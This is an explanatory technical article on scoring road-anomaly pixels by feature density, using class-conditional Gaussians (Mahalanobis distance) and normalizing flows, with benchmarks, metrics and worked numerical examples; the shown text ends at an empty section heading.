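# Gaussian and normalizing-flow density scores for road anomaly segmentation

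## What does it mean to score a pixel by feature density?

Road anomaly segmentation is the task of finding the pixels of anything in a driving image, such as a lost crate, a cow or a sofa on the road, that belongs to none of the classes a vision system learned. It builds on semantic segmentation, in which a neural network called the segmenter assigns each pixel to one of a fixed set of classes such as road, car or sky. The segmenter computes long lists of numbers before assigning the classes. One family of methods fits a probability density to those numbers on ordinary driving images, then flags the places in a new image where the numbers are improbable under that density.

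### A closed list of classes

The usual training data is Cityscapes, which Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues introduced in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016). They drove through 50 cities, most of them German, and had annotators outline the contents of 5,000 images by hand, which took more than an hour and a half per image. The training set contains 2,975 of these images. The annotations use 30 classes, and the benchmark keeps 19. Eight are people and vehicles (person, rider, bicycle, motorcycle, car, bus, truck and train), and eleven are fixed surroundings (sky, vegetation, terrain, road, sidewalk, building, fence, wall, pole, traffic sign and traffic light). Annotators marked unclear regions as "void", and training ignores void pixels, so the segmenter isn't penalized for its output there.

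For each pixel the last layer of a typical segmenter computes one raw score per class, s₁ to s₁₉. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(class c) = exp(s_c) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s₁₉))

The class probabilities always add up to one, and they depend only on the differences between the scores. Suppose a crate on the asphalt produces a score of 6 for road and 0 for each of the other 18 classes. The probability of road is then 403 / (403 + 18), or about 96%. This shows that road fits the crate much better than sidewalk or car does, but not whether road fits it well.

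In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) show a tiger that a strong segmentation model labels as a person with high confidence. The workshop version of the paper, *Fishyscapes*, shows a dog confidently labeled as road. Low softmax confidence is therefore a poor way to detect anomalies. When Blum and colleagues tested it on real photographs of small obstacles, catching 95% of the anomalous pixels meant also flagging 44.8% of the normal ones.

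Blum and colleagues added a twentieth class for unknown things and trained it on the void pixels. Anomaly detection improved, but the segmenter's accuracy on Cityscapes (the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes) fell from 80.3% to 70.4%. Void pixels also cover only a small part of what can turn up on a road. Density scoring avoids both problems in principle, because it can leave the segmenter unchanged and needs no examples of anomalies to fit the density.

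### From image to feature map

A segmenter processes an image in layers, and most intermediate layers work on a grid coarser than the image. Such a layer outputs a feature map, which holds a feature vector, the list of numbers the network computed, at each grid location. The stride of the map is the number of image pixels between neighbouring locations. For an image of 1,024 × 2,048 pixels, a map with stride 16 has 64 × 128 = 8,192 locations, and a map with stride 32 has 2,048.

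At stride 16, one vector represents a square of 256 pixels and usually draws on a wider surrounding area too. Where that area contains both road and car, the feature blends the two, which matters a great deal for false alarms. Coarse grids also represent small objects poorly. Cordts and colleagues measured this effect by shrinking the correct label maps and enlarging them again. Halving the resolution hardly changed the ordinary overlap score but clearly lowered a variant that gives small objects more weight.

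### The four steps of density scoring

1. Run a network over normal driving images and store the feature vectors. From one stride-16 layer, Blum and colleagues obtained 22 million vectors on the Cityscapes training set.
2. Fit a probability density p(z) to the stored vectors z. One option is a class-conditional Gaussian, a normal distribution for each class, which leads to a score known as the Mahalanobis distance. A more flexible option is a normalizing flow, an invertible network that maps the vectors to a simple distribution.
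3. Run the same network over a new image and compute the negative log-likelihood (NLL), −log p(z), at every location. A high value marks an improbable vector.
4. Enlarge the coarse map of scores to the size of the image, so that every pixel has one.

If each location had a single feature value that followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on ordinary roads, a value of 0 would have an NLL of about 0.9 and a value of 4 would have an NLL of about 8.9. Neither score is the probability that the pixel is an anomaly. A density can exceed one, and its scale changes from layer to layer. The method ranks pixels from ordinary to strange, but there is no natural cut-off between normal and anomalous, so someone has to choose the threshold.

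The method has changed little since 2019, although it now uses different networks. In *SAFe*, Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026) take features from two large, frozen networks that learned from images without labels. They extract the training features once and fit a flow to each of three feature maps, two with stride 16 and one with stride 32. They then add the three resulting maps into one score map with a sixteenth of the image's height and width. The flows treat every location as an independent sample, which reduces computation and lets them run on images of any size. However, any link between neighbouring locations has to come from the features or from later processing.

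### Why features and not raw pixels

A density fitted directly to the image would have to account for each pixel's surroundings. A grey pixel may belong to asphalt, a wall or a crate, and its colour is improbable only in relation to what is around it. Blum and colleagues argued that a pixel's density should ideally take in unlimited context, which no computer can handle, and that generative models of whole urban scenes were still an open problem. A feature vector already condenses the surroundings of its location. Feature vectors also follow a simpler distribution than images, so a smaller model can fit them in less training time.

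Density scores are limited by the network's features. If the network maps a crate and a patch of asphalt to the same feature vector, no density model can separate them.

Low feature density also doesn't always match the benchmarks' definition of an anomaly. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) defines an anomaly as an object that fits none of the training classes, and explicitly excludes a car in a novel colour. A density model has no such definition, so wet cobblestones can be as improbable as a crate if the training images show neither, and both will score high. How much this hurts depends on how far the test roads differ from the training roads, which varies widely across the common test sets.

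### The test sets

Blum and colleagues made Fishyscapes Static by pasting objects such as cows, sofas and aeroplanes into Cityscapes validation images, in some cases with synthetic fog. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) leave it out of their comparison in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* because pasting resembles outlier exposure (training with images of unrelated objects that stand in for anomalies), so a model may learn to recognize the pasting.

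Fishyscapes Lost and Found is a relabelled part of LostAndFound, an older collection of real images of small obstacles on German streets and parking lots, recorded with the same camera setup as Cityscapes. Blum and colleagues removed the sequences in which the obstacles are children or bicycles, since Cityscapes contains both, and labelled the background so that buildings and trees also count in the evaluation. Some papers instead use LostAndFound-NoKnown, a filtered set of 1,043 images with labels only for the road and the obstacles.

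Road Anomaly is a small set of real images with animals and other unexpected things in street scenes. Shoeb and colleagues criticize it because its camera height and viewpoint differ considerably from those of Cityscapes. Chan and colleagues cleaned and extended it into the AnomalyTrack of their SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark. The AnomalyTrack images come from the web, and the anomaly may appear anywhere and fill up to 40% of the frame. The benchmark's ObstacleTrack shows objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs, and tree stumps on many road surfaces, sometimes at night or in snow, and only the road area counts in the evaluation.

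*A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, 2025) introduces ISSU, the newest of these sets, which shows cluttered Indian roads. One test set contains still images, and the other contains video clips from a cheaper camera. ISSU also has its own training images, so a detector fitted to Indian roads can be compared with one fitted to Cityscapes. Its "road anomaly" protocol scores all labelled pixels, while its "road obstacle" protocol scores only the road and the anomalies on it.

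The sizes and pixel shares below are those that Laskar and colleagues list.

| Test set | Images | Anomalous share of all pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | 1,000 | 2.10% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 275 | 0.23% |
| Road Anomaly | 60 | 9.85% |
| AnomalyTrack | 100 | 13.8% |
| ObstacleTrack | 327 | 0.12% |
| ISSU, still images | 980 | 2.18% |
| ISSU, video clips | 1,140 | 1.20% |

### Average precision and FPR95

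At a given threshold, recall is the share of anomalous pixels that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous. Average precision (AP) is precision averaged over all recall levels, which is the area under the precision-recall curve; higher is better. FPR95 is the share of normal pixels flagged at the threshold where the detector flags 95% of anomalous pixels; lower is better. Both measures exclude void pixels. Shoeb and colleagues compute both over the pooled pixels of the whole test set, so images with large anomalies weigh more than images with small ones. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) notes that AP and FPR95 remain the primary measures on the standard benchmarks.

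Methods with similar AP can have very different FPR95. Laskar and colleagues tested RbA and EAM, two methods that score whole predicted regions, on the still images of ISSU, with both trained on ISSU without outlier data. Their APs are 75.7% and 77.1%, but their FPR95 values are 73.4% and 5.9%. The two metrics can also rank methods in opposite orders. In the ObstacleTrack results of Chan and colleagues, a method that repaints patches of road and compares them with the original has an AP of 52.6% and an FPR95 of 47.1%, while a method that resynthesizes the whole image has a lower AP, 37.2%, but a much better FPR95, 4.7%.

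Suppose a detector gives very high scores to 90% of the anomalous pixels and ordinary scores to the rest. Missing that last tenth lowers AP by at most about ten points. To reach 95% recall, however, the threshold has to drop into the range of ordinary road scores, so a large part of the image is flagged as anomalous. AP therefore mostly reflects how few false positives there are among the highest-scoring pixels, while FPR95 measures how much normal road is flagged when nearly all anomalous pixels are detected. FPR95 is important for a vehicle that must avoid obstacles, but it describes a single operating point.

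Neither measure counts objects, so a detector can miss several small obstacles and lose little of its score if it covers one large one. Chan and colleagues therefore also report scores for connected regions. Results on the public Fishyscapes validation sets also need some caution because the sets are small, with 30 images for Static and 100 for Lost and Found. The same density detector from Blum and colleagues reached an AP of 39.2% on the Static validation set and 55.4% on the test set.

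AP figures from different test sets are not comparable either, because the floor differs. If the scores are random, the flagged pixels contain the same share of anomalies as the image does, whatever the threshold, so the AP equals that share. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found it is 0.3%. (The table has 0.23% because void pixels are part of its total.)

So low a share also changes how one should read an FPR95. Take one million pixels from that test set, of which 3,000 are anomalous and 997,000 normal, and a detector with an FPR95 of 5%, which sounds respectable:

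- It catches 95% of the 3,000 anomalous pixels, which is 2,850.
- It also flags 5% of the 997,000 normal pixels, which is 49,850.
- Its precision is 2,850 / (2,850 + 49,850), or about 5.4%.

Roughly seventeen of every eighteen flagged pixels are false alarms. In general, with anomalous share π, recall r and false positive rate f,

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

On the AnomalyTrack, where about 14% of the evaluated pixels are anomalous, the same recall and false positive rate give a precision of 76%. On Lost and Found, the false positive rate at 95% recall would have to fall to about 0.29% for half of the flagged pixels to be real anomalies.

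The location of false alarms matters a good deal when anomalies cover so few pixels. If 0.3% of a 1,024 × 2,048 image is anomalous, that is about 6,300 pixels. A false alarm one stride-16 location (16 pixels) wide along a 1,000-pixel border between road and sidewalk adds 16,000 false-positive pixels.

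## How do class-conditional Gaussians score a pixel?

The simplest density for feature vectors assumes that the vectors of each class form one elliptical cloud that thins towards the edge. Gaussian discriminant analysis fits a normal distribution to each cloud, which takes a single pass over the stored vectors. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) built an anomaly score for image classifiers from these distributions in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups applied the idea to individual locations in a segmenter's feature map.

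### Means, covariances and distances

Let d be the length of a feature vector z. If N_c of the training vectors belong to class c, the mean and covariance of that class are

μ_c = (1/N_c) Σ z_i

S_c = (1/N_c) Σ (z_i − μ_c)(z_i − μ_c)ᵀ

where both sums run over the vectors of class c. The covariance S_c is a d × d matrix. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries record which features rise and fall together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new vector from the class is

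D_c²(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ S_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The inverse covariance rescales each deviation by the spread that the class normally has in that direction. The density of z under the class follows from the distance:

p(z|c) = exp(−½ D_c²(z)) / √((2π)^d · det S_c)

The determinant det S_c grows with the volume that the features of class c occupy, so a class with more spread-out features has a lower density near its mean.

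Take a class with two features, mean (0, 0) and covariance diag(4, 0.25). Its standard deviation is 2 along the first feature and 0.5 along the second. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) both lie at a Euclidean distance of 3 from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are very different:

- For (3, 0) it is 3²/4 = 2.25, which is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean.
- For (0, 3) it is 3²/0.25 = 36, which is 6 standard deviations from the mean.

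About a third of the class's vectors have a larger Mahalanobis distance than (3, 0), and about 15 in a billion have a larger one than (0, 3). The density at (0, 3) is 21 million times lower than at (3, 0).

For vectors that follow the fitted distribution, D² averages d, the number of features, so a value of 256 is typical for a 256-dimensional vector but extreme for a 32-dimensional one.

### From nineteen distances to one score

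With the 19 Cityscapes classes, every location has 19 distances. Angus, Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation*, keep the smallest (OOD, for out-of-distribution, is a common term for anomalous input):

M(z) = min over c of D_c(z)

Mukhoti, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation*, instead compute the marginal density, which weights each class by its share p(c) of the training data:

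p(z) = Σ_c p(z|c) p(c)

Where one class dominates the sum, the negative log-likelihood is approximately

−log p(z) ≈ ½ D_c²(z) + ½ log det S_c − log p(c) + (d/2) log 2π

The last term is the same for every pixel, so the main difference between the marginal density and the smallest distance is that the density also accounts for the volume and rarity of the class.

The two scores can rank the same pair of points in opposite orders. This happens if we add a second class to the example, with mean (0, 6) and a standard deviation of 3 in both directions. The squared distance to the nearest class is then 1 for (0, 3) and still 2.25 for (3, 0), so the minimum distance ranks (3, 0) as more anomalous. But if both classes are equally common, the marginal density is about 0.027 at (3, 0) and 0.005 at (0, 3), which ranks (0, 3) as more anomalous. The density at (0, 3) is low because the second class spreads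 its probability over a wide area.

With many features, the volume term matters far more than class frequency. A class whose standard deviation is 10% larger in each of 256 directions gets an NLL about 24 higher at the same Mahalanobis distance, while being thirty times rarer adds only 3.4. Among ordinary 256-dimensional vectors, ½ D² has a standard deviation of about 11. The marginal density therefore tends to give higher anomaly scores to classes with varied appearance, even when the vector's Mahalanobis distance from the class mean is no larger.

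A third option measures the distance to the predicted class only. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, chose it to reject misclassified pixels, since a pixel that the segmenter labels as road should resemble road. They tested three Cityscapes networks on four driving datasets and found that rejecting distant pixels lowered the error considerably but left more of the image unlabeled. Rejecting misclassified pixels is useful for safety, but it is a different task from finding unknown objects.

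### Why a softmax network might have Gaussian features

Lee and colleagues justified the Gaussian assumption by a link between Gaussians and the softmax layer. Suppose all classes share one covariance S. By Bayes' rule the probability of class c is then proportional to p(c) · exp(−½ D_c²(z)), and the squared distance expands to

D_c²(z) = zᵀS⁻¹z − 2 μ_cᵀS⁻¹z + μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c

The term zᵀS⁻¹z is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalized. The probabilities are then a softmax over scores that are linear in z, with weights S⁻¹μ_c and a constant for each class. A typical network's last layer has the same form.

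This doesn't prove that the features are Gaussian, since many other distributions lead to the same softmax, and Lee and colleagues claim only that the features "might" follow a Gaussian distribution. As evidence, they report that assigning each test image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as the network's softmax on three small-image datasets.

The cancelled term grows when a vector moves away from all classes by a similar amount, and only the Mahalanobis distance keeps it. Keeping it helps when an unknown object causes the movement, but hurts when a change of camera or country causes it.

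The original image results depended on two additions to the Mahalanobis distance. Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. With a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, softmax confidence detected 32.5% of the house numbers and the plain Mahalanobis score detected 54.5%. ODIN, an improved softmax method that divides the raw scores by a constant called the temperature and slightly alters the input image, detected 86.6%. The Mahalanobis score reached 96.4% only after they also altered the input and combined the distances from several layers. Angus and colleagues began their pixel version with the weaker form of the method, which used a single layer and left out the input alteration because tuning it requires anomalous images.

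Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, add that one Gaussian mixture generally can't be both the best density model and the best classifier. They keep the softmax for predicting classes and use the Gaussians only for the density.

### Which layer, and whose label?

Gaussians are easiest to fit to the network's output. Henriksson and colleagues used the 19 output values, so each covariance is only 19 × 19. Lee and colleagues had argued against this because the output is too closely fitted to the known labels. Most pixel methods instead use the last feature layer before the class scores.

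The density can also be fitted to an earlier layer. In *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020) compared layers in image classifiers using the AUROC, the probability that a random anomalous image scores higher than a random normal one (0.5 is chance). For a network trained on house numbers, the density of the first layer separated CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.991, against 0.907 for the last layer. With the two datasets swapped, the last layer reached 0.736, but the first layer fell to 0.042, so it nearly always rated an anomalous image as more normal than a normal one. Early layers were more sensitive to change in most of these tests, but this failure makes them a risky default.

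The layer also determines how many dimensions the Gaussians have. A covariance matrix in d dimensions has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, which is 131,328 for the 512 features of PSPNet, the segmenter that Angus and colleagues used. They ran out of memory and added a layer that reduces the 512 features to 32, which leaves 528 entries. Retraining PSPNet with this layer only lowered its overlap score on Cityscapes from 67.2% to 67.0%, so the segmenter evidently didn't need the other dimensions for its 19 classes. The overlap score doesn't show whether those dimensions would have helped to detect unknown objects.

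More dimensions don't necessarily help, because the inverse covariance magnifies errors in the directions where the estimated spread is smallest. *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* (2022) reports that Euclidean distance does better on some benchmarks.

Each training vector also needs a class label, and the labels are finer than the feature map. There are several ways to match them:

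- Angus and colleagues shrink the label map to the size of the feature map by nearest-neighbour sampling. On a map with stride 16, a single pixel then decides the label for a square of 256.
- Postels and colleagues enlarge the feature map to 1,024 × 2,048 by bilinear interpolation, so most of the resulting vectors are weighted averages of neighbouring ones. They group the vectors by the class that the network predicts.
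- Henriksson and colleagues use only the training pixels that the network classifies correctly.

These choices affect the fitted Gaussians as well as the scores. Near a border between car and road, a downsampled label map assigns a feature that blends the two entirely to one class, which shifts that class's mean slightly and widens its covariance. Leaving out misclassified pixels makes the Gaussians narrower, but difficult pixels of known classes then score as more anomalous at test time.

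Neighbouring vectors are also strongly correlated, so a million vectors from a few large walls carry much less information than a million independent ones. Postels and colleagues take at most 500 vectors per class and image, and Henriksson and colleagues at most 10,000.

### One covariance per class or one for all?

Lee and colleagues use a single covariance, which they call tied, for all classes. It averages the squared deviations of every vector from the mean of its own class, so it equals the average of the class covariances, weighted by class size. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that this differs from the covariance of the whole dataset, which also depends on the distances between the class means.

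*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) gives the usual reason for sharing one covariance across classes, which is that classes often have too few examples to estimate a stable one each. With d features, a class's covariance has no inverse unless the class has more than d vectors. Driving images supply millions of vectors, so this is mainly a concern for rare classes such as train.

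Sharing a covariance across classes distorts the scores when some classes vary much more than others. If a single feature has a variance of 1 on road and 9 on building, with equally many pixels of both, the shared variance is 5. A pixel 4 units from the road mean then has a squared distance of 3.2, down from 16 under road's own variance. A pixel 6 units from the building mean goes from 4 to 7.2. The building pixel now scores as more anomalous, although it lies only two of its own class's standard deviations from the mean and the road pixel lies four. If asphalt really is the more uniform class, a shared covariance is a poor choice for detecting obstacles. Angus et al. and Mukhoti et al. both fit a separate covariance for each class.

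### A mean for each position or a pooled mean?

The two groups compute the means differently. Angus and colleagues compute a separate mean for each class at each position of the feature map, so road at the bottom centre has a different mean from road at the left edge. They pool all positions to compute each class's covariance. They report that this combination did better in initial tests than the alternatives they tried, but give no figures.

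Mukhoti and colleagues pool both the mean and the covariance over positions. They argue that the segmenter's last layer applies the same weights everywhere, so the features of a class should be similar wherever it appears. As evidence, they compare class means between the two pixels in each of three distant pairs in Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. Means of the same class lie much closer together than means of different classes.

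This supports pooling but isn't conclusive for road scenes. The shared weights force road features onto the road side of the classifier's boundaries, but the features can still vary with position in directions the classifier ignores. The comparison also measures Euclidean distance between classes, whereas the Mahalanobis score depends on shifts relative to the spread within a class. Driving images have a much more regular layout than everyday photographs, with sky at the top and road at the bottom, so position may carry more information in them.

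Pooling has practical advantages. For a stride-16 map with 8,192 positions, 19 classes and 32 features, position-specific means take about five million numbers, while pooled means take 608. Each position also has only 2,975 training vectors, one per image, to divide among the classes, and some classes never appear at some positions. Position-specific means also depend on how the camera is mounted. If it is higher or tilted, ordinary road will appear where the training images had sidewalk or buildings. Neither paper compares the two options on road anomalies, but pooling seems the safer default when the camera may change.

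### Early results on pixels

The three main studies differ in most of these choices, which makes their results hard to compare directly.

| Study | Segmenter and training data | Gaussians per class | Means | Score | Anomalies in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angus and colleagues | PSPNet, Cityscapes | 1 | per position | smallest distance | SUN objects, auto-rickshaws |
| Mukhoti and colleagues | DeepLab-v3+, Pascal VOC | 1 | pooled | marginal density | none |
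| Postels and colleagues | DeepLabv3+, Cityscapes | 2 | pooled | marginal density | Fishyscapes objects |

Angus and colleagues compared seven scores, most of them adapted from image classification. One test used SUN, a collection of indoor and outdoor photographs with 3,819 label classes. They treated labels that Cityscapes lacks, such as vase, as anomalous and excluded ambiguous ones, such as wall. The other test used the India Driving Dataset, which has the Cityscapes classes plus the auto-rickshaw. In that test they evaluated only cars, which counted as normal, and auto-rickshaws, which counted as anomalous. They mixed Cityscapes images into both test sets.

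On SUN, the Mahalanobis score did best, followed by ODIN and then softmax confidence, the same order as in image classification. On the Indian roads, ODIN did best, followed by softmax confidence and then the Mahalanobis score. ODIN had an advantage because its temperature was tuned on a separate part of SUN. The paper shows the scores as bar charts, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gaps. All methods did much worse than on whole images, where the original papers had reported values of about 0.95 and above. In his thesis, *Towards Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (2019), Angus had concluded from a single new dataset that the image-level ranking carried over to pixels, but that conclusion changed when the study covered two datasets.

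Angus and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but their observations suggest a cause. Many SUN objects have little in common with a street, and their features probably lie far from every class mean. *COMBOOD* (2026), a later paper on image classification, describes the Mahalanobis distance as effective for such far anomalies but unsatisfactory for near ones. An auto-rickshaw, with its wheels and windshield, is a near anomaly, and in one example both segmenters that Angus and colleagues tested labelled it as a car.

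Angus and colleagues found that a network trained on German roads gave the same classes a higher average anomaly score on Indian images than on Cityscapes, so they restricted the test to cars and auto-rickshaws. They measured this shift with softmax entropy, not the Mahalanobis score, so we can only infer how it affects the Mahalanobis distances.

The two effects could reverse the ranking, as in this invented example. An Indian car has squared distances of 60 from the car class and 90 from the truck class, while an auto-rickshaw has squared distances of 55 and 57. The minimum distance ranks the car as more anomalous, 60 against 55. With a shared covariance and equally common classes, the probability of "car" is almost 100% for the car but only 73% for the auto-rickshaw, so softmax confidence ranks them correctly. The softmax cancels the shift that all distances share, which the minimum distance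 retains. Softmax confidence would still fail on an auto-rickshaw that the network confidently labels as a car, and Angus and colleagues show such a case for softmax entropy.

Part of the lead on SUN may come from the score responding to unfamiliar images in general. Many of the normal pixels in that test come from Cityscapes itself, and all the anomalous ones come from a different collection of photographs, so such a score would do well without being particularly good at locating unknown objects.

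Mukhoti and colleagues instead tested whether low density coincides with wrong predictions. On Pascal VOC, their density did better at most thresholds than softmax entropy, an ensemble of three networks, and dropout sampling (repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off). One run of the density method took 264 milliseconds, compared with 876 for the ensemble and 1,577 for dropout sampling with five runs. A plain softmax run took 275 milliseconds, so the Gaussians add no noticeable delay. In one example, the density was low across a large misclassified patch where softmax entropy was high only along the edges. These results show that pooled Gaussians are practical for segmentation networks, but the study included no unknown road objects.

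Postels and colleagues ran the most direct early test on road anomalies. They took a DeepLabv3+ network that others had trained on Cityscapes and used the 256 features of its last layer before the class scores. They fitted a mixture of two Gaussians to each class on a set of 100,000 vectors. The covariances were tied, which most likely means that the two Gaussians of a class share one matrix. They fitted the density without anomalies but chose these settings for the best AP on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images, so the settings depend on anomaly data.

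| Score on Fishyscapes | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 2.9% | 45% |
| Dropout sampling | 9.8% | 38% |
| Gaussian mixture density | 3.1% | 24% |

The density has the best FPR95 of the three but hardly any advantage in AP over softmax entropy. Postels and colleagues describe the same pattern in the precision-recall curve, which is very poor at low recall and good at high recall. In their example images, unknown objects have low density, but so do many other parts of the scene, including an uncommon street texture, and these false alarms keep the AP low.

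An FPR95 of 24% is still far too high for practical use. The softmax figure matches the 44.8% that Blum and colleagues measured on Lost and Found, so this is presumably the same test set, with 0.3% anomalous pixels. At 95% recall, about one in 85 flagged pixels would then be a real anomaly, compared with about one in 158 for softmax entropy.

Postels and colleagues could not tell whether the weakness came from poorly fitted densities or from feature collapse, in which a network maps unfamiliar input to the same features as familiar input. Mukhoti and colleagues, who study image classifiers, suspect feature collapse. They use networks with shortcut connections between layers and apply spectral normalization, which limits how strongly each layer can stretch its input. On a difficult set of unfamiliar photographs, Gaussians fitted to the features of such networks reached an AUROC of 59% to 63%,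 against 52% for an older network without shortcuts. Better features help somewhat, but these figures are close to chance and don't concern road scenes. A poor fit remains just as plausible an explanation for the DeepLabv3+ result.

### What one Gaussian per class cannot represent

A normal distribution has a single peak and elliptical contours, but the features of a segmenter's class are often too varied to fit that shape. Vojíř, Šochman and Matas (2025) point out in *PixOOD* that wheels and windshields are both labeled car but look very different, so their features differ too. An image classifier summarizes the whole car in one vector, whereas a segmenter has separate vectors for each part, so the features of one class can form several clusters.

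A Gaussian fitted to separate clusters has its peak between them. If half the vectors of a class lie around −5 on some feature and half around +5, each with a standard deviation of 1, the fitted mean is 0 and the fitted variance is 26. A vector at 0 then has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, the most normal score possible, although the class has almost no vectors there. An unknown object whose features fall into that gap will go undetected. Vectors well outside both clusters also get low distances, because the fitted variance is 26 times that of either cluster.

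Curved or lopsided clouds of feature vectors cause similar errors. Many networks set negative feature values to zero, so values pile up at zero with a tail on only one side. Postels and colleagues avoid this by using the features from just before that step.

The obvious remedy is to use several Gaussians per class, which can cover wheels and windshields separately, but this requires choosing their number and fitting them iteratively. Postels and colleagues got their best validation AP with two per class, but their test results were still weak. Vojíř and colleagues dropped the covariances, represented each class by a set of typical vectors, and measured the Euclidean distance to the nearest one. GMMSeg, a later segmenter, learns Gaussian mixtures during training, so its features can adapt to the density model.

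## How does a normalizing flow score a pixel?

A normalizing flow is an invertible network that maps feature vectors to a standard normal distribution. It can fit clusters, curved shapes and skewed tails that a single Gaussian misses. The density of an original vector depends on where the network maps it and how much the network stretches the space around it. Blum and colleagues fitted such a flow to the features of a Cityscapes segmenter for the first version of Fishyscapes and called the method "learned embedding density".

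### From a change of variables to a score

Take a single feature z and a map that halves it, η = z/2. An interval of width 0.02 around z becomes an interval of width 0.01 around η. Both hold the same share of the vectors, so the density at z must be half the density at η. For any smooth invertible map g, a small interval of width dz becomes |g′(z)| dz wide, and equal probability on both sides gives

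p(z) = p(η) · |g′(z)|

With d features, the Jacobian J takes the place of the derivative. It is the d × d matrix of the derivatives of every output with respect to every input, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which g enlarges a small volume. The change-of-variables formula is then

log p(z) = log p(η) + log |det J|

The flow maps z to a vector η of the same length, and the model assumes that η follows a standard normal distribution. Writing out that distribution gives the anomaly score:

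−log p(z) = ½‖η‖² + (d/2) log 2π − log |det J|

A vector gets a high NLL if it lands far from the origin or if the map compresses the space around it. Training minimizes the average NLL over the stored feature vectors. The flow can't just push every vector to the origin, because the determinant term penalizes compression. In one dimension, halving all values raises the determinant term of every NLL by log 2, or 0.69, so it lowers the average NLL only if the values were too spread out before.

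A single Gaussian is the special case where the flow is the linear map g(z) = S^(−1/2)(z − μ), which centres the vectors and rescales them to unit variance in every direction. Then ‖η‖² is the squared Mahalanobis distance, −log |det J| is ½ log det S, and the formula gives the Gaussian NLL of the previous section. Other flows can stretch the space by different amounts at different points.

### What a coupling layer computes

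Computing the determinant of an arbitrary d × d matrix takes on the order of d³ operations. With 256 features that is about 17 million for one layer at one location, and a stride-16 map has 8,192 locations. An affine coupling layer avoids the problem by splitting the vector into two parts, z_a and z_b, and changing only the second:

η_a = z_a

η_b = z_b ⊙ exp(s(z_a)) + t(z_a)

Here ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A neural network reads z_a and outputs a log-scale s and a shift t for every feature in z_b. The Jacobian then has four blocks:

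| | with respect to z_a | with respect to z_b |
|---|---|---|
| η_a | identity matrix | 0 |
| η_b | derivatives of s and t | diagonal matrix with entries exp(s) |

The upper right block is zero, so the matrix is triangular and its determinant is the product of the diagonal entries. Its logarithm is just the sum of the log-scales:

log |det J| = Σ s_j

However complicated the network makes the lower left block, it does not affect the determinant. In *Learning Densities in Feature Space for Reliable Segmentation of Indoor Scenes*, Marchal, Moraldo and colleagues (2019) credit an earlier flow, NICE, with this triangular design. Real NVP, which both they and Blum and colleagues use, builds on NICE.

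The layer is also easy to invert. Since η_a equals z_a, the network yields the same s and t from η_a, and z_b = (η_b − t) ⊙ exp(−s). Inverting the layer doesn't require inverting the network, so any network can be used. Anomaly scoring only runs the flow forwards, but invertibility guarantees that the density p(z) integrates to one.

### One layer by hand

Let z = (1, 2). Suppose the network takes the first value as input and outputs a log-scale of −0.7 and a shift of −0.5 for the second.

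1. The first coordinate stays at 1.
2. The second becomes 2 · exp(−0.7) − 0.5 = 0.993 − 0.5 = 0.493.
3. The log-density of (1, 0.493) under a two-dimensional standard normal is −log 2π − ½(1² + 0.493²) = −1.838 − 0.622 = −2.460.
4. The log-determinant is the single log-scale, −0.7.
5. The log-density of z is −2.460 − 0.7 = −3.16, so its NLL is 3.16.

Without the layer, the NLL of (1, 2) under the standard normal would be 4.34. The layer lowers it because, in this model, the second value has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0 when the first value is 1, so a second value of 2 is only half a standard deviation from the mean.

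The network's scale and shift depend on the first value. But in a joint Gaussian, the mean of one feature given another can change only linearly with the other's value, and its spread is constant.

### Why the channels change places

A single coupling layer leaves z_a unchanged, so the model treats those features as independent standard normal values, whatever their real distribution. Adding more layers with the same split doesn't help, because scaling and shifting z_b twice by amounts that depend only on z_a is the same as scaling and shifting it once.

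Blum and colleagues' Real NVP therefore shuffles the channels, the positions in the feature vector, after each coupling layer. The order is random but fixed, so the map stays invertible. The next layer can then rescale features that the previous one left unchanged. If every layer leaves half of the channels unchanged, a given channel has about a one in four billion chance of passing through 32 layers unchanged. A permutation doesn't change volumes, so it adds nothing to the log-determinant.

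The flow has 32 steps, each with a coupling layer, a batch normalization layer and a permutation. Batch normalization subtracts a mean from each channel and divides by a standard deviation, which helps keep a deep stack trainable. At the start of training, every coupling layer leaves its input unchanged, so the flow begins close to a plain Gaussian and learns to deviate from it.

### Fitting the flow to Cityscapes

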